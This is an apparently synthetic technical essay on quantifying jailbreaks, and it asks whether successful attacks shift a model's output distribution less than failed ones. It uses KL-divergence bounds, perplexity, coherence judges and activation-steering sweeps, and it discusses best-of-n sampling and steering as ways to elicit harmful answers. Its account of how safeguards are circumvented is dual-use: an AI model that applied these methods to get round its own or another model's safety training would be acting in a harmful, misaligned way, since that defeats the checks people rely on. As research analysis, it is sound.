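# How far jailbroken outputs diverge from clean ones, and what that says about attack success

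## Clean outputs, attacked outputs and how their difference is measured

A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker may reword the question, append odd characters, alter an input image, or change numbers inside the model while it runs. Researchers usually grade jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or, more often, another model) labels as harmful compliance. They can also measure how much the model's output differs from what it would have been without the attack.

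One hypothesis linking the two measurements is that successful jailbreaks change a model's output less than failed ones do, because a perturbation strong enough to stop the model from refusing can also stop it from writing coherently, and incoherent output is useless to an attacker. No study has established this in general, and it seems backwards at first. A safety-trained model normally refuses a harmful request. A successful attack turns that refusal into an answer, which seems like a very large change, while an attack that leaves the refusal in place changes almost nothing.

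The hypothesis is less odd if "output" means a set of probabilities rather than a finished text, and if "failure" includes attacks that make the model's text incoherent as well as attacks the model resists. Even then, whether it holds can depend on the measure of change and the starting point used.

### Refusals as probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, fragments of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything written so far. Software picks a token from this next-token distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A clean run is the model's output, or its next-token probabilities, for a request without a perturbation, and an attacked run is the corresponding result from the same model with the perturbation in place.

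A refusal is then the most likely result of a clean run, but rarely the only possible one. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) base a theory of jailbreaking on the assumption that harmful answers keep some probability after safety training. An output distribution is in the "harmful zone" if the combined probability of all harmful answers reaches a set threshold, and in the "safety zone" otherwise. An attack works by moving the distribution into the harmful zone, which takes only a small change if the clean distribution is already near the threshold.

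*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an older form of refusal training, in which developers taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with training that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a cautious partial answer can score higher than a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places such work in a growing line of research on safe responses that give reasons and suggest alternatives. A clean run on a newer model may therefore be several paragraphs of general, on-topic advice. An attack that extracts the withheld details from such a model might change far fewer tokens than one that has to overturn a one-line refusal.

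Attackers can perturb a model at several points. A text perturbation changes the words of the prompt, for instance by rephrasing the request or adding a suffix. An image perturbation changes the pixels of an input image. An embedding perturbation directly alters the vectors that the model converts tokens into before processing them. Activation steering adds a chosen vector, multiplied by a strength coefficient, to the model's internal activations while it generates, as Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Steering Externalities*.

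The sizes of these changes have no common unit. Su and colleagues note that researchers can limit an image perturbation to a pixel distance too small for a person to notice, whereas any change to a written prompt is perceptible. Output probabilities offer a common scale for comparing all of these changes.

### KL divergence at a single token

The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Its unit here is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Write P for the attacked run's distribution and Q for the clean run's. Then

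KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y. Each term takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by how often the attacked run produces that outcome. The total is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

Take one position in a response, and pretend that only two things can happen there: the model starts to refuse or it starts to comply. The clean run gives refusal a probability of 0.9 and compliance 0.1. Under attack the figures are 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence of the attacked run from the clean one is

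KL(attacked‖clean) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154 nats.

Swapping the roles gives a different number:

KL(clean‖attacked) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116 nats.

So an attack can triple the chance of compliance at a cost of about 0.15 nats, with refusal still the likelier outcome. That is the sense in which a jailbreak that works on some attempts can stay close to a clean run that nearly always refuses. (How small the change can get for a given chance of success has an exact answer, the minimum divergence.)

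The gap between the two directions of KL divergence grows with stronger attacks. If a perturbation cut the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.001, KL(attacked‖clean) would be about 2.29 nats and KL(clean‖attacked) about 5.89. The first direction weights outcomes by their probability under the attacked model, so it is large when the attack produces text that the clean model would almost never produce. The second weights outcomes by their probability under the clean model, so it is large when the attack nearly eliminates something the clean model usually does, such as refusing. A study that reports "the KL divergence" without its direction therefore omits important information.

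Some researchers avoid choosing a direction for KL by using a symmetric measure. Symmetric KL adds the two directions together, which gives 0.270 nats in the first example, though some researchers halve the sum. Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. It gives 0.032 nats in the same example and can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693. This limit keeps the value finite, but attacks that change the output distribution by very different amounts can get nearly the same score.

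There is some precedent for simplifying refusal to a single output token. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) does so because this takes little compute to calculate and optimise. The study checked the simplification by counting how often a failed plain request and its successful jailbroken version drew the same first word from the model. This was rare for most jailbreak methods but very common for a few, and for those few the first word can't be used to distinguish a refusal from an answer.

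### From one token to a whole response

A response is a long chain of such positions. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define the divergence between two models over every string they could write. Nobody can add up infinitely many strings, but the chain rule of probability breaks the total into steps:

KL over the whole response = Σ over positions t of the average of KL( P(next token | text so far) ‖ Q(next token | text so far) )

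The average in each term is over texts that the attacked run, P, writes. To estimate it, one samples a response from the attacked run, computes the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position, adds these up, and averages the sums over many samples. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average and varies no more than the cruder method, which averages the log probability ratios of whole sampled responses. The cruder method can return a negative number, although the true divergence is never negative. Such noise matters when comparing individual successes with individual failures.

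Both distributions in each term condition on the same preceding text. If the clean run has written "I'm sorry, but" and the attacked run has written "Sure, here is", their next-token predictions will differ enormously, but mostly because their openings differ. An unperturbed model given the two openings would also show that part of the difference. Scoring both runs on the same text removes this effect and leaves the difference that the perturbation causes at that point.

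Several studies follow this rule but choose different texts. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) compares an unsafe model with two safe ones, and at each position feeds all three the token that the unsafe model chose. Xiong and colleagues had a third model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, answer harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, kept the 125 answers that a classifier judged harmful, and measured the divergence between steered and unsteered models token by token along those answers. In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) study an attack that aims to slow a model down rather than break its refusals. They score the model with and without an adversarial suffix on text that the attacked run produced, and call this a "matched comparison".

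What a measured divergence means depends on the text used to compute it. The chain rule for KL(attacked‖clean) requires text from the attacked run, and the rule for KL(clean‖attacked) requires text from the clean run. Jones and colleagues compute the clean-to-attacked direction on attacked text. This suits their purpose of penalising local changes, but the results do not add up to either whole-response divergence. Nor do results computed on text from a third model, as in *Steering Externalities*. Those measure how differently two models would continue a harmful answer that has already begun, but not how often either model would begin one.

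Whether divergence is summed or averaged over tokens can change which of two outputs of different lengths appears farther from its clean run. A successful attack might add 5 nats over the first five tokens of a 400-token answer and 0.01 nats at each token after that, for a total of 8.95 nats and a mean of about 0.022 nats per token. A failed attack might add 0.1 nats at every token of a 40-token refusal, for a total of 4 nats and a mean of 0.1. The successful attack then diverges more by total but much less by mean. Since harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, dividing by length could be enough to produce a finding that successful attacks diverge less.

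One way to avoid this is to compare the same number of opening tokens from each output. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses the first 50 tokens because the well-behaved responses in one of its experiments averaged several hundred tokens, while the malicious and steered ones were far shorter. In the invented example, a five-token window would give 5 nats for the success and 0.5 for the failure. But a short window misses outputs that start well and deteriorate later, so a careful comparison would report totals, means and a fixed window.

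### Three places to measure from

Studies of attacks measure divergence from different reference distributions. The most direct is the clean run on the same request. Xiong and colleagues use it when they compare a steered model with its unsteered original, and Jones and colleagues use it when they remove the suffix and keep the rest of the prompt. A low value means that the perturbation has changed little about how the model treats the request. For a harmful request, that often means the model still refuses, but it can also mean the model was already close to complying without the perturbation.

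Another reference point is the average output over benign prompts. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* while testing whether attackers could evade their jailbreak detector. They averaged the raw output scores of Meta's Llama 2 over harmless questions and measured how far other outputs were from that average. Outputs for the harmless questions were 0.03 to 0.62 away from it, with a mean of 0.21. Outputs for attacks that used an automatically optimised suffix were 0.2 to 0.5 away, which is within the harmless range, so this distance alone would not pick out the attacks.

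A low value here means that the output resembles the model's response to an ordinary question, not that it is close to the clean run, so a result under one reference does not carry over to the other. A clean refusal can itself be some way from the benign average, since few ordinary questions draw a refusal. In principle, a jailbreak could bring the output nearer to that average while taking it farther from the clean run. In the one example that Candogan and colleagues plot, however, the divergence from the benign average rose as the attack got closer to succeeding.

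The third approach measures how probable the attacked model's output is under the unperturbed model. Researchers usually report this as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Jones and colleagues compute the perplexity of attacked outputs given the prompt without its suffix, to gauge how natural the output looks as a reply to the original request. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of steering along features tied to refusal, discards any completion whose perplexity under the unsteered model exceeds e⁵, or about 148. Low perplexity means only that the text is probable under the clean model, which is also true of polite refusals and some kinds of nonsense.

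### Divergence, perplexity and coherence

It is tempting to treat perplexity under the clean model as a cheap substitute for divergence from it. The two are related, but they can move in opposite directions. If the attacked run writes the text and the clean model scores it, the expected negative log-probability is

KL(attacked‖clean) + entropy of the attacked run

where entropy measures how unpredictable the attacked run's own output is. A perturbation that makes the output more predictable lowers the second term, and may lower it by more than it raises the first.

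In the single-token example, the clean run has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.325 nats and a perplexity of about 1.38 on its own text. If a perturbation makes the model refuse every time, the KL divergence from the clean run rises from zero to 0.105 nats. Entropy drops to zero, and perplexity under the clean run's probabilities falls to about 1.11. The output has moved away from the clean run, but its text is now more likely on average under the clean run's probabilities.

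Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, found the same effect in real models while testing whether activation steering could leave a hidden watermark in text. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, moderate steering towards formal or complex language lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 of its normal level, because the text became more generic. Pletenev therefore measured distortion as the absolute change in log-perplexity, so that decreases counted as well as increases.

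Perplexity was more misleading under stronger steering, because broken output is often repetitive and a repeated phrase is very easy to predict. At one setting the perplexity ratio was only 1.15, although one completion in ten had become stuck repeating itself. Pletenev therefore excluded any setting at which more than 5% of completions were empty or had fewer than half of their four-word sequences unique. Besides limiting perplexity, *Look Before You Steer* rejects completions that have fewer than five tokens or repeat a single token more than 15 times in a row.

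Both studies try to detect a loss of coherence, meaning how fluent, consistent and on topic a response is. Perplexity is at best a rough guide to it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered two mid-sized models towards various personas and found no clear correlation between perplexity and coherence overall, though in one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity broadly followed the decline in coherence when steering was in the positive direction. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were no better a guide. For nearly every persona, they changed by less than half a percent, even at steering strengths where the text had already become incoherent.

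For this reason, many studies ask a judge model to read the response and score its coherence directly. Not every paper uses the word this way. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) reports a "coherence" metric that is the average log-probability of the text under a separate language model, which is perplexity in another form. A judge's coherence score also measures only how the text reads, so a high-scoring answer to a harmful request may still be wrong and useless to the person who asked.

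### Two ways for an attack to fail

An attack can fail because the model still refuses, or because it stops refusing but produces incoherent output. An attack success rate counts both as zero, but the refusal diverges very little from the clean output, while the incoherent output diverges greatly.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived steering vectors from models trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and tested whether the vectors made a normal model misbehave more widely. They counted a response only if a judge found it harmful and gave it a coherence score above 50. With stronger steering, the share of responses that met both conditions rose, then fell as the output became degenerate. A low share can therefore mean either that weak steering left the model's safeguards intact or that strong steering left it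 unable to write coherently.

Without the coherence scores, a reader might mistake the fall at high strength for a recovery of good behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes this risk in a similar experiment. Adding a direction to a model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers at first, but one step past the range in which responses stayed fluent, coherence collapsed and the measured rate dropped. Yet at the highest dose, every response that was still coherent was misaligned. Another safeguard is to compare methods at the same average coherence, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does by searching for the steering strength at which each method reaches it.

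A toy calculation with invented figures shows what is at stake for the hypothesis. It adds a third outcome, nonsense, to the single-token example, and the clean run gives that outcome a probability of one in a thousand.

| | Refuse | Comply | Nonsense | KL(attacked‖clean), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Attack after which refusal survives | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
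| Attack that usually succeeds | 0.200 | 0.799 | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Attack after which output falls apart | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 4.29 |

The last two attacks suppress refusal equally well but move the freed probability to different outputs. Divergence is about three times as large when that probability goes to something the clean model almost never writes. The hypothesis looks right when the successful attack is compared with attacks of that sort, but it is plainly wrong for attacks that leave the refusal in place, since the successful attack diverges hundreds of times more than they do.

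If a study pools its failed attacks, its result will therefore depend on the mix of failure types. If half of the failures leave the refusal in place and half produce nonsense, their average divergence is about 2.14 nats, and successful attacks appear to change the output less than failed ones. If nine in ten leave the refusal in place, the average falls to about 0.43 nats, and the same successful attacks appear to change the output more than failed ones.

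## The least divergence a successful jailbreak requires

To make a harmful answer more likely, an attack has to change the model's output distribution, and there is an exact lower limit on how much. Call p the probability of a harmful answer in the clean run and q its probability in the attacked run. Whenever q is larger than p,

KL(attacked‖clean) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The right-hand side is the minimum divergence. It applies to every kind of perturbation because it depends only on the model's output. Raising the chance of a harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.9 requires at least 3.82 nats, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 requires at least 0.79. The bound gives the hypothesis some support, since it shows that an attack can succeed with little divergence. It also provides a rival explanation for the same pattern that doesn't involve coherence.

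### Sorting responses into two classes

The proof puts every possible response into one of two classes, harmful answers and everything else. The second class includes refusals, safe advice and nonsense. For a harmful answer y, the attacked run's probability is q times the share of its harmful answers that are y, and the clean run's is p times the corresponding share. The log ratio therefore splits into two parts:

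ln( attacked(y) / clean(y) ) = ln(q/p) + ln( attacked(y | harmful) / clean(y | harmful) )

The same split works for the other class, with 1 − q and 1 − p in place of q and p. Averaging over the responses that the attacked run writes gives

KL(attacked‖clean) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q K₁ + (1 − q) K₂

Here K₁ is the KL divergence between the two runs' harmful answers alone, and K₂ is the same for their other responses. KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last two terms cannot increase the total, and the remaining terms give the bound.

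Those last two terms are the excess divergence. They measure changes in the mix of harmful answers and the mix of other responses, apart from any change in the chance of harm. In the earlier example with three outcomes, less than 0.001 of the successful attack's 1.37 nats is excess. For the attack that produces mostly nonsense, nearly all of the 4.29 nats is excess, because the chance of compliance barely changes. An attack that made harmful answers more detailed, or put them in another language, would also add to the excess, so excess divergence does not always indicate damage.

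The same proof works for any class of responses, including nonsense. An attack that raises the probability of nonsense from 0.001 to 0.7 must diverge by at least 4.22 nats. This is the best theoretical argument for the hypothesis, because it shows that frequent incoherence requires a large divergence when the clean model rarely writes incoherently. But the argument works only if harmful answers are less rare than nonsense. If the clean run gave a harmful answer once in ten million attempts, reaching q = 0.9 would require at least 14.2 nats, more than three times the minimum for nonsense.

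### The cheapest possible attack

An attack meets the bound exactly if it keeps the clean run's relative probabilities within each class. For example, if one harmful answer is twice as likely as another in the clean run, it must remain twice as likely under the attack. Such an attack multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by q/p and that of every other response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). For p = 0.01 and q = 0.9, those factors are 90 and about 0.1.

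At each step, this ideal attack favours tokens that make the clean model more likely to end up giving a harmful answer. Once the text so far determines whether the answer will be harmful, the jailbroken and clean runs make the same predictions. If the first token determines this, all of the divergence occurs at that token.

The ideal attack only makes the clean model's occasional harmful answers more frequent, so its harmful answers are coherent if those are. Several studies show that safety-trained models sometimes give harmful answers without a jailbreak. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tests five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when 10,000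 responses were sampled per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The paper prints one of Llama's rare harmful answers, which is fluent and on topic, opening with a warning about the law and then giving general steps.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested Llama 2 on 50 harmful requests and found no harmful answers when they made each request once. When they collected 100 responses to each unchanged request, every request drew at least one response without a stock refusal phrase. A stricter judge, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, found a harmful answer for only half the requests. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the question.

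Both p and the minimum divergence therefore depend on the judge. A judge that counts any non-refusal as a success will put some nonsense in the harmful class, and the ideal attack would then reproduce that nonsense in proportion. In the three-outcome example, such a judge would give the attack that produces mostly nonsense a success rate of 0.8. The hypothesis would then have to explain a successful attack that diverges by 4.29 nats.

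Sampling many responses from the unperturbed model and keeping a harmful one if any appears reaches the minimum exactly, at least in principle. If the judge only sorts responses into the two classes, selection leaves the relative probabilities within each class unchanged, so it adds no excess divergence. At p = 0.01, 230 samples raise the chance of a harmful answer to 0.9, and the kept response's distribution diverges from the clean run by 3.83 nats. Researchers often estimate the divergence of this method, called best-of-n sampling, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 4.44 nats here. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is only an upper bound. It also notes that the method's efficiency makes it an effective way to jailbreak a model if the selection favours harmful output. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) build on this connection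 in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, treating a jailbreak as ordinary alignment towards the opposite goal.

Best-of-n sampling also makes it unclear what counts as an attack. Each response comes from the clean run, but selecting one of them changes the distribution of the final output. A study that compared next-token probabilities would find zero divergence, even when one of the responses is a successful jailbreak.

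### A 20-token example

Failed attacks can have a lot of excess divergence. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, the first token decides whether the model complies, and the clean run complies with probability 0.1. Run A raises that probability to 0.9 and adds 0.02 nats of divergence at each of the other 19 tokens. Run B raises it only to 0.3 but adds 0.5 nats at each of the others.

| | Chance of complying | First token, nats | Other 19 tokens, nats | Total, nats |
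|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.38 | 2.14 |
| Run B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 9.50 | 9.65 |
| Attack with no effect | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Run A succeeds three times as often as Run B with less than a quarter of the divergence. The minimum divergence accounts for most of Run A's total and almost none of Run B's. The calculation requires only that Run B's extra changes don't raise the chance of compliance. Its text could still be coherent, since half a nat per token could come from a change of style.

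Over a short window, the comparison reverses and Run A diverges more than Run B. Run A's divergence is more than eleven times Run B's at the first token, and Run B's does not exceed it until the fifth.

The last row of the table shows that an attack that changes nothing fails with zero divergence, and no successful attack can have less. A defensible version of the hypothesis therefore has to be about attacks that change the output substantially, and compare those that make a harmful answer more likely with those that change the output in other ways.

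### Easy requests and hard ones

The minimum divergence rises steeply as the clean run's chance of a harmful answer falls:

| Clean chance, p | Cost of reaching q = 0.5, nats | Cost of reaching q = 0.9, nats | Cost of certainty, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 7.96 | 9.21 |
| 0.0000001 | 7.37 | 14.18 | 16.12 |

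Once p is small, each tenfold drop adds about 2.3 times q to the minimum divergence. Jailbreaking a request that the model refuses only weakly therefore requires much less divergence. This can make successful attacks seem to change outputs less than failed ones do, even if no output becomes incoherent.

Suppose an attacker causes only the divergence needed for a given chance of success, and stops when that chance reaches 0.9 or the divergence reaches 1 nat. On a request with p = 0.3, the attacker stops at 0.79 nats and usually succeeds. On a request with p = 0.01, the attacker reaches the 1-nat limit with a chance of only about 0.36, so the attack usually fails. The successful attack diverges less than the failed one, but only because its request was easier. Real attack methods often follow a similar pattern, stopping early when they succeed and continuing when they do not.

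Requests do vary this much. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that it was small but above zero for many queries, including jailbreak prompts that usually drew refusals. Angell and colleagues estimated this probability for individual requests. For one about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and 2 in 10,000 from Qwen2.5-7B. By the formula, raising that chance to 0.9 would require a divergence of at least 12.2 nats for Phi-4 and 7.3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

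Small changes in wording had a large effect on the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it adversarial. For the xenophobia request, the most effective rephrasing raised that chance to 0.19 for Phi-4 and 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. The minimum divergence needed to reach 0.9 from those wordings falls to 1.2 and 0.5 nats, respectively. The measured divergence will therefore be far smaller if the rephrased request is treated as the clean run than if the original is, even if the final output is identical.

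In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured how much requests differ in difficulty under random perturbation, defining difficulty as minus the logarithm of a request's average success rate. Across four instruction-tuned models, mean difficulty ranged from 2.75 to 4.40, and the standard deviation between requests ranged from 0.55 to 1.89. The spreads are more informative than the means, which partly reflect the design because Biroli adjusted the strength of the perturbation for each model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the largest spread, a request one standard deviation easier than average succeeded about 44 times as often as one that was one standard deviation harder.

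The simplest remedy is to compare successful and failed attacks on the same request, with the same wording as the clean run. Another is to estimate p and q for each request, subtract the minimum divergence and compare the remainders. This takes many samples, because at p = 0.0001, 10,000 clean responses contain one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues sample from a model steered towards compliance, then weight each response by how much more or less likely it is under the original model. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

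### What real attacks can reach

The bound assumes the attacker can choose any output distribution. Real attackers control the distribution only indirectly, through a suffix, an image change or a steering vector, so even their best attack may diverge from the clean outputs by much more than the minimum.

The sampling method of Angell and colleagues runs into this difficulty. The ideal distribution to sample from is the clean model's own output restricted to harmful answers, which is also the least divergent attack for q = 1. Its divergence from the clean run is exactly ln(1/p). There is no efficient way to sample from it directly, so the researchers looked for the closest match among steered models. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers, but it also increased the mismatch with the original model and made the estimates noisier. To limit the mismatch, they could blend in the original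 model's predictions, or steer only the opening tokens and let the original model write the rest.

Training methods also fall short of the ideal. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the largest possible increase in average reward for a given KL divergence. The solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ sets the penalty on divergence, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If harmful answers earn a reward of 1 and all other responses earn 0, this is the two-class reweighting described above.

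Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several methods on making answers safer and on writing better summaries. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit, but three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell substantially short. These methods can adjust a model's weights over many steps, whereas a suffix or a single steering vector offers much cruder control, so jailbreaks probably also diverge more than necessary. Experiments are needed to determine whether this excess is larger in failed attacks than in successful ones, because the theory does not cover that question.

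### Why training leaves harmful answers within reach

All of these minimum divergences are finite only because p, the clean run's probability of giving a harmful answer, is above zero. If p were zero, the minimum would be infinite. Su and colleagues trace the remaining probability to a standard part of safety training, which rewards preferred answers but penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The optimum has the same exponential form as above. Training can make the factor on a harmful answer tiny, but no finite penalty on that answer makes the factor zero, so any answer the earlier model could give remains possible.

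The main theorem of Su and colleagues assumes an attacker who can move the output distribution a limited distance towards the harmful zone. The guaranteed chance of finding a jailbreak grows with that distance, and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. They conclude that jailbreaks are unavoidable under their assumptions, but the theorem does not show that real prompts can move the distribution that far. They also argue that the threshold for the harmful zone should be very small, since an attacker can keep asking until one harmful answer appears. Raising p, the probability of a harmful answer, from 0.001 to a threshold of 0.01 would require a divergence of as little as 0.014 nats, a tiny fraction of what a reliable jailbreak needs.

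Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, explain how a prompt could achieve the larger shift. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes the odds between the two according to how probable each component finds it:

new odds = α/(1 − α) × (prompt's probability under the ill-behaved component) / (its probability under the well-behaved one)

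Text that is much more typical of the ill-behaved component raises that component's weight. If each added sentence contributes at least β nats of evidence on average, a prompt of about (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved component's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Like the minimum divergence, this length grows with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences.

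In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. For Llama 2 13B chat, they estimated from their fit that behaviour would change after about three sentences, which roughly matched what they observed. If a prompt only reweighted the two components, switching completely to the ill-behaved one would produce a divergence from the original mixture of at most ln(1/α), or 18 to 30 nats. Real prompts also change what each component writes next, so their divergence could be higher or lower.

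The evidence for this account is indirect. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. They tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration rather than answers to dangerous requests, and their guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes. But analysis of models' internals is consistent with the account. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks mostly exploit directions of change from refusal to answering that can already be detected at the original harmful request.

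Safety training may make some bad behaviour easier to elicit. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in its counterpart without safety training. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also separates it more sharply from good behaviour, so that each sentence of a hostile prompt has more effect.

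## Steering experiments on the strength and direction of a perturbation

Activation steering lets researchers strengthen, weaken or redirect a perturbation while keeping the request the same. They need this control to find out whether failed attacks have more excess divergence than successful ones.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers it represents the token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, uses 5,120 of them per token. A steering vector is another list of the same length, and during generation software adds it to the activations at one or more layers:

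new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

The coefficient α is the steering strength. When α is zero, the attacked run is identical to the clean run, and larger values push the model further in the same direction. To find a direction, researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Since the wording of the request never changes, outputs at every strength can be compared with the same clean run. Differences in difficulty between requests therefore don't distort comparisons between strengths, at least when the same requests appear at every strength. However, the method requires access to a model's internals, which few attackers of commercial systems have. α also has no fixed unit, because doubling the length of the vector has the same effect as doubling α. A strength of 3 may therefore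 be a much bigger push in one experiment than in another.

### A strength sweep on 313 harmful requests

The steering experiments by Cao and colleagues are the clearest test of perturbation strength. They computed their steering vector by running Qwen3.5-27B and a copy fine-tuned on insecure code on the same prompts, then averaging the difference between the two models' activations. They gave the steered model 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, at each of five steering strengths.

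A judge model recorded whether each response was a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rated how convincing (c) and how specific (u) it was, each from 1 to 5. The harmfulness score was

(1 − r)(c + u − 2)/8

and any score above zero counted as harmful. That is a low bar, since a response that does not refuse needs only a 2 on one of the two scales. A success also had to pass the study's coherence threshold, which a clear refusal can pass too.

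| Strength | Coherent and harmful | Coherent | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.3%) | 313 | 94.1 |
| 2 | 27 (8.6%) | on graph only | on graph only |
| 2.5 | 117 (37.4%) | on graph only | on graph only |
| 3 | 40 (12.8%) | 63 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4.3 |

As steering strength increased, the number of successful responses rose from one to 117, then fell to zero as the responses became incoherent. At strength 3, 250 of the 313 responses failed the coherence test, but 40 of the remaining 63 were harmful, compared with one in 313 at strength 1. The incoherent responses that Cao and colleagues print from strengths 3 and 5 contain repeated formatting markers or almost nothing.

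The hypothesis therefore fits only the part of this curve past the peak. Even there, the support is indirect, because Cao and colleagues measured only coherence, not KL divergence. We can reasonably guess, but not confirm, that the broken output at strength 5 diverged more from the clean run than the successes at strength 2.5 did.

Cao and colleagues warn that the sweep does not establish a universal best strength or a sudden switch in behaviour. In their other experiments, which fixed the strength at 3, success rates ranged from 0.3% to 33.6% depending on which group of layers in the same model they steered. A strength of 3 was past the peak in the sweep, but with a different group of layers it gave a success rate close to the sweep's best.

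The direction of the perturbation also mattered. When Cao and colleagues instead used the vector from a copy fine-tuned on secure code, all 313 responses at strength 3 were coherent and none were harmful. This attack failed because the model kept refusing. The comparison does not completely isolate direction, because they did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code perturbation may also have been smaller.

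The rise and fall occurs in more than one model and extends beyond harmful requests. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deceiving the user. As they raised the strength, the behaviour usually became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance to the question dropped steadily. Their judge scored the behaviour separately from coherence, so the decline was not simply the result of a rule that discarded incoherent text. Misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner than personas and formatting habits. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, kept becoming more pronounced as the strength increased.

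Bas and Novak also tested whether a vector works better when the two sets of examples used to build it are further apart in the model's activations, and found almost no correlation (−0.05). In a test with a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering before quality collapsed. The study relied on judges' scores throughout and did not measure divergence.

### Why success can rise and then fall

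Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the pattern with a simplified language model. Its vocabulary divides neatly into concepts, and it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. In this model, steering multiplies each token's clean probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to one:

steered(y) = clean(y) × exp(α M(y)) / Z(α)

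M(y) compares, on a logarithmic scale, the token's likelihood after texts that express the target concept with its likelihood after the contrasting texts. Z(α) is the normalizing factor. The formula has the same form as the optimum for training with a divergence penalty, with M in place of the reward and α in place of 1/λ.

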